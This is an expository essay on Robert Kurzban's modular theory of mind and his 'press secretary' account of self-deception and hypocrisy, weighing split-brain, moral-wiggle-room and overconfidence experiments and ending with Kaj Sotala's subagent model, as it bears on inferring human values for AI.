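# Kurzban's modular mind and its "press secretary" as a model of inconsistent human values

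## Why Kurzban says the mind has no single set of beliefs and preferences

Modularity of mind is the thesis that the mind consists of many distinct mechanisms, each with its own job, rather than one general-purpose reasoner. Psychologists and philosophers have argued over it since the early 1980s. Robert Kurzban, an evolutionary psychologist then at the University of Pennsylvania, defended it rather combatively for a general audience in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010). He argues that natural selection assembled the mind from specialised parts that often fail to share information, and that this is why people hold contradictory beliefs, alternate between patience and impulsiveness, and break the moral rules they apply to others. In his account, the part that speaks for a person is more like a government's press secretary than its president.

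Kaj Sotala summarised Kurzban's book in 2011 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In 2019 he began publishing his own model, in which "subagents" with separate goals compete over what a person does. Both models are relevant to value learning, the attempt to infer what people want from their statements, choices or feedback so that an AI system can act on it. Value learning usually assumes that a person has one consistent set of wants, which Kurzban denies.

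### From specialised tools to walled-off information

Kurzban uses "module" to mean an information-processing mechanism specialised for some function. A module need not be in one place in the brain. *Modularity and Buzzy*, Sotala's (2011) summary of the second and third chapters of Kurzban's book, compares a module to a subroutine that runs fairly independently of the rest of a program.

One reason to expect many modules is that a specialised tool can do its job better than a general one. A toaster works well because its designer could assume the thickness of the bread and the current from the socket. A butane torch can do more jobs but makes worse toast. Programmers split a task into narrow subproblems for the same reason, and bodies have separate hearts and livers. H. Clark Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, add a computational reason. Any body of data permits an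 essentially unlimited number of inferences, and a mechanism with built-in assumptions about its problem can skip most of them. Selection should therefore have favoured many narrow mechanisms over a few broad ones.

Kurzban says that a mechanism can learn and still be specialised. The immune system learns, for example, and it is specialised for defence against pathogens. That is fair, but the immune system can also build antibodies against pathogens it has never encountered, so a mechanism with a single function can still handle a very wide range of things. We therefore can't infer how many separate stores of belief a person has from the fact that mental mechanisms have specialised functions.

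Kurzban borrows Braitenberg's vehicles, imaginary toy cars whose sensors drive their wheels directly. If a heat sensor drives the car backwards at speed 2 and a light sensor drives it forwards at speed 5, the car moves forwards at speed 3, even though neither sensor has received a signal from the other. A designer could add a wire that lets the light sensor switch off the heat sensor. But if every sensor needs a wire to every other, the tenth sensor needs nine new wires, and a car with a hundred sensors has 4,950 of them. Natural selection should therefore link two mechanisms only where the link is useful enough to justify the extra wiring. Information in one module may then never reach another, so contradictions between them can last a lifetime.

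Both steps leave gaps. On the first, *How (not) to bring psychology and biology together* argues that an evolutionary explanation almost never entails a particular psychological mechanism, because one evolutionary explanation can fit many psychological ones, and vice versa. Efficiency is therefore a reason to look for modules but doesn't prove they exist. On the second, a reader who commented on Sotala's summary pointed out that a network can lack most direct links and still have a path from every node to every other. A shortage of direct links is therefore as consistent with slow, indirect sharing as with no sharing. Only observation can settle whether two parts of the mind are cut off from each other.

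### Patients, shoppers and illusions

Kurzban's first chapter opens with split-brain patients. To treat their severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. In the best-known case, experimenters showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to the right, then asked the patient to point to related pictures. The right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and the left hand pointed to a snow shovel. When the experimenters asked why, the patient readily answered that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Speech depended on the left hemisphere, which had no information about the snowy scene. Psychologists call this confabulation, an invented explanation that the speaker sincerely offers as true.

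Kurzban thinks it is a mistake to ask what the patient believed the shovel was for. We can ask what information each hemisphere had and how each moved the body. In his view, once we know that, there is no further fact about what "the patient" believed. Elsewhere in the book, he makes fun of a philosopher who wrote, about two subsystems with opposite beliefs, that "the person cannot, of course, be both S1 and S2", and he especially enjoys the "of course".

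Kurzban rejects the idea that "the patient" just means whichever part answers when spoken to. He argues that this part has no special authority, since in the shovel case it was wrong about why the patient's own hand chose the shovel.

He then argues that surgery only exaggerates gaps that exist in everyone. Experimenters laid out four identical pairs of panty hose, and shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they mentioned colour or texture. A man with a phantom limb, who would have said that his arm was gone, reached for a cup with the missing hand and cried out in pain when the experimenter pulled the cup away. Visual illusions are the most familiar example. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and one line still looks longer after the viewer has measured both.

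The stockings show that people can lack access to the causes of their own choices, which is important but doesn't involve two contradictory beliefs. The phantom hand and the illusion come closer, since the perception persists even when the person sincerely asserts otherwise. Even there, the barrier blocks only some information. Some pictures look meaningless until someone explains what they depict, so spoken information sometimes reaches vision. Long experience may also affect what people see. In a letter to the London Review of Books, Charles Lindholm of Boston University recalled that the physician W.H.R. Rivers, on an expedition in 1898, found Melanesians less prone to the Müller-Lyer illusion than Europeans. The phantom hand and the illusion are also cases of perception, where almost everyone already accepts some modularity, and Kurzban needs the same result for preferences.

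### Split-brain research since the book

The basic finding has held up for complete cuts. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely severed with a fourth, BT, who had kept about one centimetre at the back, in the splenium. Blindfolded patients named objects held in one hand, for example, or felt a touch on a finger and indicated the matching finger of the other hand. The three complete cases showed the classic disconnection. The researchers predicted that only visual information would cross between BT's hemispheres, because anatomists associate the splenium with vision. He passed every test, including those of touch and language, as a person with an intact corpus callosum would.

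BT is one patient, and the team first examined him almost six years after surgery, so his brain had had time to reorganise. Still, the result is a problem for the analogy between surgical gaps and natural ones. If one centimetre of fibre can carry every kind of information the tests covered, then any separation of information in a healthy brain, which has all its fibres, must come from how its mechanisms use the information that reaches them, not from missing connections.

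Even patients with a complete split may be less divided than the classic picture implies. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, report that in their earlier study two split-brain patients could respond to stimuli on either side of the visual field with either hand or in speech, well above chance, which should be impossible on the classic picture. In the 2023 experiments they tested a patient known as DDC. He first judged whether two briefly flashed shapes were the same, and beat chance when both were on one side. He did no better than chance when there was one on each side, yet he reported high confidence on 52% of those trials, compared with 21% when the shapes shared a side. In a second task, which made him work step by step, a square or circle appeared, and then a separate symbol told him whether to report it. Here he could combine information from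 opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the cut destroys fast, automatic integration but that slower, deliberate integration remains possible.

Critics suspect cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere passes hints to the other through small movements, such as touching the other hand. Pinto and colleagues answer that such hints carry perhaps one bit of information, too little for most of their earlier tasks. This answer is weaker for the step-by-step task, since a choice between a square and a circle is exactly one bit. DDC's misplaced confidence still fits Kurzban's account very well, because DDC didn't realize that the comparison had failed.

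*How to Live in the Moment* (2025) describes it as contested whether split-brain findings reveal a disunity of consciousness and, if so, which kind. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) starts from the paradox that the operation should leave two dissociated streams of experience, yet patients report largely unified experience. The shovel story remains good evidence that people explain actions whose causes they cannot access, but it is much weaker evidence that the patient is not a single subject.

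### The locked refrigerator

Some people lock their refrigerators at night to keep themselves from snacking. The economist Steven Landsburg finds this puzzling because a person with settled preferences would either not want the snack and leave it alone, or want it and have no reason to make it harder to get. His solution, described with open bafflement in Econlib (2007), still assumes that each person has a single set of preferences. He argues that midnight eating also harms a spouse, so people look for partners with a visible taste for self-control, which gives those who have that taste a reproductive advantage.

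Kurzban abandons the assumption that a person has a single preference. A reviewer for Times Higher Education (2011) explains that various cues can make the modules in charge of snacking more impatient than those concerned with health, and that no overseer decides between them. In an online discussion of his paper *Modularity and decision making* (2011), Kurzban described self-control in general as a conflict between modules for immediate gains and modules for gains over time.

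In a made-up example, a snack module values eating at +4 and a health module values it at −3. The person eats when the weighted sum of these values is above zero. Seeing food raises the snack module's weight from 0.5 to its full value of 1.

| Situation | Snack module | Health module | Sum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food in sight | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × (−3) = −3 | +1 | eats |
| Food out of sight | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 1 × (−3) = −3 | −1 | abstains |

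A single fixed value *v* for eating, with abstaining counted as zero, can't describe this person, because the first choice requires *v* > 0 and the second requires *v* < 0. The modules' changing weights also explain the lock. In the evening, with the food put away, the sum is −1 and the person turns the key. At midnight, being in the kitchen restores the snack module's full weight, and the sum rises to +1. If the effort of opening the lock subtracts 2, the total falls back to −1 and the person returns to bed. An agent with a fixed *v* would never buy the lock, since it would be unnecessary if *v* were negative and a nuisance if *v* were positive.

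In this example, both modules feed the same sum, and neither is isolated from the other. The inconsistency comes entirely from a weight that changes with the cue. Kurzban explains both contradictory beliefs and contradictory preferences by modularity, but this example suggests that they may need different explanations.

Economists also have an explanation without modules. In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a single agent multiplies the value of everything in the future by a factor below 1. In another constructed example, the factor is 0.6, a snack is worth 4, and the later harm to health counts as 5. At midnight, eating is worth 4 − 0.6 × 5 = +1. Earlier that evening, when both the snack and the harm are in the future, it is worth 0.6 × (4 − 5) = −0.6. Because the preference will reverse by midnight, the agent has a reason to use the lock in the evening.

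Choices made over time cannot easily separate the two accounts. *Predicting Hunger* describes a field experiment in which people chose a snack a week ahead and chose again when it was time to eat. This design can catch a reversal, but the delay shrinks just as the food comes within reach. A sharper test would hold the delay constant and change only the cue. Kurzban's reminder not to visit the supermarket when hungry fits that test. The meal may be days away whether or not the shopper is hungry, so if hunger leads the shopper to buy more sweets, discounting by delay cannot fully explain the choice. However, a single agent whose tastes vary with hunger could still make the same choice.

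### Fodor's objections and the meaning of "module"

Jerry Fodor, the philosopher whose book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) started the modern debate, reviewed Kurzban in the London Review of Books in 2011 and found the arguments "thoroughly unconvincing". Fodor's own concept of a module is much narrower. His modules are fast, automatic, mostly perceptual, and encapsulated, meaning that a person's beliefs do not affect the processing inside them. This is how he explains why the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length. He thinks reasoning works differently, because any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other.

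Fodor's main objection concerns ordinary inference. Someone who believes that the shop is shut and that the refrigerator is empty will usually believe both together and act accordingly. If the two beliefs are in separate modules that do not communicate, something still has to combine them, and Fodor calls it an executive. He warns that a theory that explains contradictions by preventing beliefs from being combined will probably rule out many harmless combinations too. He adds that people's actions often succeed, and that only rational inference by an agent explains why.

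Preferences depend on context. For example, a person may like wine but not at breakfast. Kurzban thinks modules handle this better than a long list of preferences would. Fodor objects that each entry on the list will need its own module, one for coffee and another for coffee in the morning, so modules would be no more economical. The refrigerator example suggests that he overstates this, because two modules and an adjustable weight can cover many situations. But a single agent could use the same adjustable weight, so the two accounts are about equally economical.

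Kurzban mostly sidesteps the demand for an executive. In an extract from the book, Kurzban (2011) quotes an older line of Fodor's, that there "had also better be somebody who is in charge", and says he does not know what "somebody", "in charge" or "me" mean in it. He guesses that the conscious modules do relatively little of the mind's work. This response does not help solve the inference problem.

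Barrett and Kurzban had already published a better answer, arguing that a mechanism counts as a module because of its specialised function, whether or not it is automatic or encapsulated. They distinguish the information a mechanism can access from the information it can process. A search engine, for example, has access to the whole web and does one specialised thing with it. Enzymes share a pool of molecules, and each binds only those that fit, without central direction. Even the rule for deriving "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" operates on representations of one particular form, so it can be a module under this definition. Another module could then also connect P to Q, and context can be one more input.

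Barrett and Kurzban say this does not make the idea empty, because a theory of what a mechanism is for predicts which inputs will affect it. They cite experiments in which participants picked the cards they would turn over to check for violations of the rule "If you have worked for 15 years then you receive a pension". Some participants took the worker's point of view and others took the employer's. The logic of the rule was the same for both groups, but the first group looked for employers who withheld deserved pensions, while the second looked for workers who received undeserved ones.

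However, this defence weakens Kurzban's explanation of contradiction, which depends on modules not sharing information. The functional definition no longer guarantees that they don't. Barrett and Kurzban even expect selection to favour systems that reconcile contradictory information before a person acts. A reader can accept every module in the 2006 paper and still expect people to be fairly consistent. How divided a person is has to be worked out separately for each pair of mechanisms, because calling them modules does not show how much information they share.

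Pietraszewski and Wertz (2022), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the dispute over modularity is ill-posed because its participants confuse levels of analysis. One can describe a person as an agent with beliefs and reasons, or describe the mechanisms that process information inside that person. On this view, Fodor's "somebody in charge" and Kurzban's many modules need not conflict, much as a firm can have a strategy that no single employee carries out. Jonathan Egeland, in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, replies that their position has three major problems. Their distinction still counts against Kurzban's boldest claim, because showing that a mechanism has parts does not show that it is a mistake to talk about the whole person's beliefs.

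The same commenter on Sotala's summary raised the simplest objection, that a single database can hold contradictory statements on two different lines. Contradictions are evidence of separate modules only if each module keeps its own contents consistent, and nobody has shown that modules do. Better evidence would be knowledge that guides one response but persistently fails to guide another.

Barrett and Kurzban discuss one such case, an experiment in which people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like faeces even though they knew it was fudge. Fehr and Henrich argued that this knowledge did affect people's behaviour, since they would eat the fudge for a fairly small sum. Barrett and Kurzban drew the opposite conclusion, because people normally pay to eat fudge, and anyone who has to be paid to eat it is still disgusted by something they know is harmless.

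## What the press secretary does, and how well experiments support it

Missing links between modules would explain why people are sometimes wrong about themselves, but not why their mistakes tend to be flattering. If the links were missing only by chance, unduly modest people should be as common as vain ones. Kurzban argues that some of the gaps are useful. The modules that speak for a person serve to influence what others think, and they can do this better without some of the information in other modules.

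### What reaches the modules that speak

A press secretary presents an organisation in the best possible light without outright lying. In the television series *The West Wing*, the President is hiding a disease from the public. His press secretary asks whether there is anything about his health that she needs to know, and is careful not to ask whether there is anything she should know. He can then keep the secret without lying to her, and because she doesn't know it, she can face reporters without lying.

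Kurzban thinks the mind works in a similar way. Only some of the information a person's modules process reaches the modules that produce speech, and information that would hurt the person if revealed tends not to. The speaking modules use the rest to assemble the most favourable account that other people will not be able to refute. The speaker sincerely believes this account, as the split-brain patient with the shovel believed his.

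Kurzban and Athena Aktipis had developed this idea in a 2007 paper, *Modularity and the Social Mind*. They proposed a set of mechanisms, the "social cognitive interface", whose function is to manipulate other people's impressions of one's traits, abilities and prospects. Their output has to be plausible, but it need not be accurate or agree with information elsewhere in the mind. The press secretary is essentially the same idea under a different name.

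The evolutionary argument is that our ancestors' survival and reproduction depended on other people choosing them as mates, friends and group members. A best friend, for example, helps in hard times and takes one's side in most disputes. Loyalty and intelligence are hard to measure, so people judge them by what they see and hear, which gives an advantage to anyone who seems slightly better than they are.

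Kurzban makes two separate claims, that people gain by not knowing something and that they gain by believing something false. The case for the first, strategic ignorance, is fairly simple. Strategic ignorance means avoiding information that would harm a person if others knew they had it. Knowing about something bad often creates a duty to act. Someone who learns that a cat is trapped in a burning building must either risk going in or look callous. In one version of the trolley problem, 87% of respondents said it was wrong to push a man onto the tracks to save five others, and 62% said it was wrong not to push him. If the same people answered both questions, at least 49% thought both options were wrong, so they would do best not to learn of the situation at all.

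Someone with several sexual partners may avoid a test for sexually transmitted infections because people blame those who knowingly endanger a partner more than those who never found out. But others can learn to recognize this strategy. American courts sometimes consider whether a person "knew or should have known" of a risk, which removes much of the benefit of staying ignorant.

### Why a false belief has to be defensible

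Kurzban's stronger claim is that the speaking modules may contain false information even when other modules have something more accurate. False beliefs don't help, though, when other people can easily check them. A man who is five feet tall gains nothing by believing he is six feet tall, because everyone can see that he isn't. If a tribe admires lion tamers but puts anyone who claims to be one in a cage with a lion, falsely believing you are a lion tamer would get you killed.

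If lions are rare, a person does best with a flattering belief that guides what they say and an accurate one that guides what they do when a lion appears. Suppose a reputation as a lion tamer adds 2 points a day, a lion turns up on one day in twenty, a mauling subtracts 100, and the ridicule for backing out subtracts 10. Someone who acts on the false belief averages 2 − 100/20 = −3 a day. Someone who boasts and then backs out averages 2 − 10/20 = +1.5, more than the 0 for a modest person who never boasts.

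However, an ordinary liar who knows the truth also averages +1.5. A false belief is better than a lie only if listeners can detect lies, for instance from nervousness. In a large review of experiments, Bond and DePaulo (2006) found that people distinguished lies from truth only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers, whose theory says that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, respond to critics on this point in *Reflections on self-deception* (2011). They think that the usual experiments understate detection, since the liars are strangers with little at stake and nobody questions them further. Their objection is reasonable, but it leaves the rate at which people detect lies, which is central to the theory, poorly measured.

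Eric Funkhouser (2021) argues in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling* that a belief can act as a social signal only if people discuss and display it. This rules out most perceptions, memories of particular events, and beliefs about the best way home from work. He also suggests that people may be unable to hold a belief with no connection to evidence, so a belief that serves as a signal will usually come with rationalisations.

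Unlike Kurzban, Funkhouser regards these signals as full beliefs, which affect how people vote and what they judge to be wrong. Kurzban's lion tamer needs a belief that does not guide his actions once he enters the cage. To tell which view is right, we would have to see whether people still act on their flattering beliefs when a mistake would hurt them.

### Hypocrisy without a plan

Kurzban explains moral hypocrisy by the same division of labour. A person benefits when others obey a rule against adultery, and may also benefit from breaking it. One set of modules produces the condemnation and another produces the affair, each doing what it evolved to do. The person never has to plan to cheat.

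In *Hypocrisy*, Kurzban says he thinks an organism with one central system behind both its words and its actions would do as it said. He concludes that human actions, because many systems cause them, are "guaranteed not to be mutually consistent". He says we should still hold people accountable for hypocrisy but not be surprised by it.

"Guaranteed" is too strong, since separate modules can share information. An organism with a single central system could also be a hypocrite, since it might benefit from condemning theft in public and stealing in private. Hypocrisy alone is therefore weak evidence for modules. The evidence would be stronger if people took steps to avoid learning that their conduct conflicted with their principles, and economists have looked for this behavior.

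### The moral wiggle room experiment

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang used a dictator game, in which one player decides what both receive. In the open version, the dictator could either take $6 and leave the other player $1, or give each of them $5. Of 19 dictators, 14 chose the equal split.

In the hidden version, dictators saw only their own payoffs, $6 or $5. The other player's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, the $6 option gave the other player $5 and the $5 option gave them $1. Dictators could click a button for free to find out which payoffs applied.

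Anyone who cared enough to choose the equal split in the open version had a reason to click to see the other player's payoffs, since clicking was free. Let *a* be the value a dictator places on each dollar the other player receives. With the payoffs in view, the equal split is better when 5 + 5*a* > 6 + *a*, that is, when *a* is above ¼. Without looking, taking the $6 is better for any value of *a*, because the other player gets $3 on average either way. Looking lets a dictator with *a* above ¼ switch in the half of cases where switching helps, which is worth ½(4*a* − 1) on average, or 50 cents when *a* is ½.

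Even so, 14 of the 32 dictators in the hidden version did not look, and 12 of those 14 took the $6. Sixteen of the 32 had the original payoffs, and only 6 of those 16 chose the equal split.

A click takes some effort and delays payment, and people may feel less guilty about failing to click than about actively avoiding the facts. Tara Larson and Monica Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these differences by giving dictators two folders, one marked to reveal the other player's payoffs and one marked not to. Everyone had to open one of them, and the results were very similar to those of the original experiment.

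| Experiment | Chose equal split, payoffs shown | Chose equal split, payoffs hidden (original payoffs) | Did not look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, Weber and Kuang | 74% | 37% | 44% |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% | 53% |

The replication had only 54 students, half of them dictators. Its percentages correspond to seven of nine dictators choosing the equal split in the open version and two of nine in the hidden one. The reported p-value of 0.028 matches a one-sided test on those numbers, while a two-sided test gives about 0.057. Three of the five dictators who looked and found a conflict took the $6 anyway, so they could not have claimed ignorance.

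The share of dictators who do not look also overstates how many people are avoiding the truth. A purely selfish dictator has no use for the information, and about a quarter of the original dictators were selfish even when they could see both payoffs. The relevant people are those who are generous when informed but selfish when they can avoid being informed. *More Moral Wiggle Room*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, describes an experiment better suited to finding them, because it tested the same people in both conditions. When they could see both players' payoffs, 40 of 63 gave heavy weight to the other person's. According to the post, people preferred not to know when knowing would have led them to make a sacrifice.

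The effect varies a lot between laboratories. When Lind and colleagues closely copied the design, 78% of dictators looked at the hidden payoffs, and hiding them made no significant difference to how many chose selfishly. *Ignorance by choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu, Ivan Soraperra and colleagues, provides the best overall estimate. It covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points. That is less than half the drop in the original experiment, but the number of participants makes it hard to dismiss.

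### An excuse for whom?

Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people act fairly because they dislike appearing unfair, "either to themselves or others". Kurzban's theory is mainly about how people appear to others. If people are mainly protecting their opinion of themselves, the press secretary is the wrong explanation for their ignorance, even though the ignorance is real.

The folder experiment was double-blind, so neither the experimenters nor the other players could tell which dictators had looked or what they had chosen. Ignorance could not have protected anyone's reputation, yet about half the dictators chose not to look. Vu and colleagues likewise read their evidence as consistent with people seeking excuses so that they can keep a positive self-image.

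Kurzban could reply that truly anonymous choices were rare in our evolutionary past, so the modules operate as if someone might find out. This reply is less convincing because people do respond to anonymity. Kurzban reports from his own laboratory that they punish an unkind player much less when nobody will know about it. If anonymity greatly reduces punishment but strategic ignorance persists, the theory should explain the difference, and preferably predict it.

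People can also have reasons to avoid information that are unrelated to morality or an audience. *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, by Pete Trimmer, Richard McElreath and colleagues, starts from the standard economic result that free information never has negative value, because a person can always act as if they had not received it. A model of deliberate ignorance therefore has to add something, such as an audience that learns the person has found out, or feelings about the belief itself.

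One of the models they discuss concerns an HIV test. In simplified notation, a person avoids the test when

*pT* + *C* < *D*

where *p* is the probability of a positive result, *T* is how much treatment would help, *C* is the value of satisfying one's curiosity, and *D* is the expected unpleasantness of having to think about the disease more. If no treatment exists, *T* is zero and avoidance becomes more likely.

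Kurzban explains the same pattern socially. Friends trade favours over many years, so someone who is expected to die soon is a poor investment, and news of an untreatable disease can only do harm if it leaks out. His explanation ignores the sympathy and help that sick people often receive. But the main difficulty is that both explanations predict that people will avoid tests for untreatable diseases, so the avoidance doesn't show which is right. A guarantee of secrecy might, because it should make testing more attractive to people who fear a leak and make no difference to people who dread the result.

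The same chapter uses Huntington's disease to distinguish ignorance from false belief. Someone with one parent who carries the mutation has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A person who follows the rules of probability and refuses the test still believes the chance is 50%. In other models, people choose their beliefs, so the same untested person can believe the chance is 0%. The wiggle room experiments are evidence only about ignorance, because a dictator who declined to look didn't have to believe anything false.

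### Does believing a claim make it more persuasive?

For a long time, there was very little direct evidence for the stronger claim, that self-deception helps people deceive others. In *Protesting too much*, a 2011 commentary on von Hippel and Trivers, Ryan McKay, Danica Mijović-Prelec and Drazen Prelec called it "almost entirely speculative". Researchers have since run some good tests.

*Deception and self-deception*, by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019), reports two experiments with 688 people in total. Participants did a difficult cognitive task, and half of them then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. When asked privately how well they thought they had done, this half was significantly more overconfident than the rest. The experimenters also gave participants partly random feedback, which raised some people's confidence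 by chance. Those people were more persuasive in the conversations that followed.

Without the random feedback, confident people might have been more persuasive because they were more charming or had done better. Solda and colleagues (2020), in *Strategically delusional*, also found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others. Given the chance, these people also searched for information in a way that made good news more likely, so strategic ignorance may be one source of strategic error. There was only suggestive evidence that the extra confidence made people more persuasive.

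Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign speakers to a side at random. Before the debate started, speakers had already come to favour their assigned side, and this bias affected their answers to factual questions even when they were paid for accuracy.

These experiments support the claim that people come to believe what it would be useful to persuade others of. They give much less support to Kurzban's further claim that an accurate belief survives in another module. A debater may have only one belief, which has changed. Paying debaters for accuracy did not reveal a separate, accurate belief, but the sums were small, and physical danger might have revealed one. On this evidence, debaters seem more likely to hold what Funkhouser calls full beliefs than beliefs that govern only what they say.

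### Self-deception without a self

Von Hippel and Trivers describe all this as self-deception. In *Two problems with "self-deception"*, Kurzban (2011) agrees that being wrong can be socially advantageous, but objects to both "self" and "deception". If the mind is a collection of modules, there may be no "self" to deceive. Deception also normally requires someone who knows the truth and someone else who is misled. A module for speech can have flattering information while a module for action has accurate information, without any module having deceived another.

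The modular account resolves an old puzzle about how one person can both know a truth and hide it from themselves, but it is less clear that the account makes new predictions. Von Hippel and Trivers can describe most of the same experiments while still using the word "self", and critics asked them whether self-deception requires two representations at all. If a biased search for information is enough, a person could be strategically wrong without holding an accurate belief, and the modules would have no conflicting beliefs to keep separate.

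McKay and colleagues offer a more serious alternative. They ask why everyone isn't a psychopath if smooth deception is so valuable, and answer that people deceive themselves because they want to see themselves as moral. In this process, which they call self-signalling, one subsystem produces statements and actions, and another interprets them as evidence about what kind of person one is. The two cannot share information internally, so the second has to judge from outward behaviour, much as a stranger would. This theory also divides the mind, and it differs from Kurzban's mainly in making the self, rather than other people, the audience.

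Self-signalling can explain why people keep repeating things that they don't quite believe. The interpreting subsystem may discount a boast because the motive for it is obvious, but it has no such reason to discount an admission of failure. So a person may keep saying "I'm happy in my marriage" without being convinced by it, because stopping would be a devastating admission of failure. Kurzban's account gives no reason for this doubt, because it holds that the speaking modules simply believe the flattering claim.

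An experiment by Quattrone and Tversky (1984) fits self-signalling well. Participants held an arm in very cold water, exercised, and then put the arm back in the water. Some had heard that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold longer after exercise, and others had heard that they tolerate it for less time. Participants tended to change their times in whichever direction suggested a healthy heart, though doing so could not have improved their hearts. Only 9 of the 38 admitted trying to change their times. An experimenter was present, so the audience was not purely internal, but impressing someone else seems an unlikely motive for taking one's arm out of the water early.

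It is harder to tell which account the overconfidence experiments support. Confidence rises when there is someone to persuade, which seems to support Kurzban. But McKay and colleagues can argue that people who are about to exaggerate for money first raise their opinion of themselves to avoid feeling like liars, and that any gain in persuasiveness is a side effect.

The debating results are harder to explain as guilt avoidance. Everyone at a tournament knows that speakers argue for the side they were given, so debaters have little guilt to avoid, yet their beliefs moved anyway. The folder experiment supports the guilt explanation, because people avoided the facts when no one else could find out. Flattering errors may serve mostly to persuade other people, while wilful ignorance about harm may serve mostly to protect one's opinion of oneself. A direct test would vary the audience and the guilt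 separately in one experiment.

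## How Sotala's subagents produce conflicting behaviour

Kurzban explains lapses of self-control as conflicts between modules, but he doesn't say how one impulse overrides another at a given moment. Sotala's 2019 model gives a mechanism, which he introduces by designing an imaginary robot.

### From Kurzban's book to *Multiagent Models of Mind*

Sotala has worked as a software developer, an emotion coach and a researcher on the long-term consequences of advanced AI, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. In 2011 he wrote that Kurzban's book might be the best psychology book he had read. He planned to summarise its chapters on self-control, but his fourth and last post on the book ends with the argument for useful false beliefs.

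In *The curse of identity*, also from 2011, Sotala applied the idea of modules to his own life. As a student who wanted to work on humanity's most important problem, he had taught himself to feel guilty whenever he relaxed, attempted twice the recommended course load, and burned out. Later he became spokesman of the Finnish Pirate Party, although he hated talking to strangers on the phone. He thought that modules that evolved to impress others had replaced his goals with the goal of appearing to pursue them. On this account, the reputation modules do more than a press secretary, because they change what a person does as well as what the person says. One reader objected that burning out and harming one's own party bring very little prestige. Sotala answered that what matters is what the person considers prestigious.

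That post does not name Kurzban. Sotala began *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of 22 posts, in January 2019. Its opening post, *Sequence introduction*, lists neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation among his sources. Neither the introduction nor the posts on Internal Family Systems and akrasia, which contain the core of the model, mention Kurzban. In the introduction, Sotala plans to discuss self-deception later, including subagents that keep dangerous beliefs out of awareness, but he connects this with *The Elephant in the Brain* by Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson. So Sotala knew Kurzban's ideas well eight years earlier, but these texts do not show that he based his own model on those ideas.

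### A robot that avoids catastrophes

In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, Sotala describes a robot that learns by trial and error and has to survive its mistakes. It has built-in sensors for damage and low battery, which produce a distress signal. When distress passes a threshold, the robot drops everything else to escape, and it stores a memory of the situation and what led up to it. It uses these memories to train a fear model, which estimates how likely a new situation is to end in catastrophe. After burning its finger on one stove, the robot should be wary of other stoves, but not so wary that it can't enter a kitchen.

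A fear model reacts only when danger is already near. The robot therefore also trains managers, subagents that predict what would set off a fear model and block actions that would lead to it. Sotala adapted this from a 2017 paper by Saunders and colleagues, in which a program learned what actions a human supervisor would forbid and then blocked them. Firefighters are subagents that act once the fear has started and do whatever shuts it down. A default planner picks the action it predicts will bring the most reward. It resembles the rational agent of economics but has very little power.

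The subagents influence each other through a global workspace, a store that holds one item at a time and that all the subagents can read. Sotala took this idea from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's 2014 book *Consciousness and the Brain*, in which the contents of the workspace are roughly the contents of consciousness. Each subagent submits items, such as an emotion or an intention to make breakfast, and those that submit the same item combine their votes. At each step, a random draw picks one item, with odds proportional to its votes. The robot acts on an intention only if it stays in the workspace for several steps.

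A workspace weakens Kurzban's argument from wiring, because a hundred mechanisms need only 100 links to a shared store instead of thousands to each other. Contradictions last instead because the store holds only one item at a time. Kurzban suspects that conscious modules receive little information beyond what they need for their own jobs, whereas in Sotala's model consciousness is the channel through which all the other parts receive information about what is going on.

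### A vote about dinner

Sotala doesn't say how many steps an intention has to last. Suppose it is three, and that each draw is independent. The planner gives "cook" 2 votes, and a manager that has learned to keep the robot away from the stove gives "look at phone" 6. Cooking then has a 1 in 4 chance of winning any draw and a (¼)³ chance, or 1.6%, of winning the first three. The phone's chance of winning the first three is (¾)³, or 42%. Otherwise the draws continue until one option has won three in a row.

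| Votes for cooking | Votes for phone | Cooking wins the first three draws | Phone wins the first three draws | Cooking is the first to win three running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.6% | 42% | 6% |
| 2 | 1 | 30% | 4% | 85% |

In the second row, the manager has relaxed and gives the phone only 1 vote, but the planner's preference has not changed. Someone watching the robot would see it go from almost never cooking to usually cooking, and might reasonably conclude that it had come to like cooking. The rule that an intention must last also gives any majority more than its share of the actions. For example, with a quarter of the votes, cooking gets only 6% of the actions.

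The manager doesn't have to favour phones. If it spreads its 6 votes evenly over three distractions, each of the four items has a 1 in 4 chance in every draw. The chance that one item wins all of the first three draws then falls from 44% to 6%, so the robot mostly dithers. Sotala suspects that overactive managers are the main cause of many forms of procrastination, and this version of the example shows how they could stop a person from doing anything at all.

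A manager can also vote for an action it doesn't otherwise favour in order to block another one. If a curious subagent proposes poking the hot stove, a manager may learn that voting for "cook" keeps that proposal out of the workspace. The robot then cooks partly because cooking prevents it from poking the stove.

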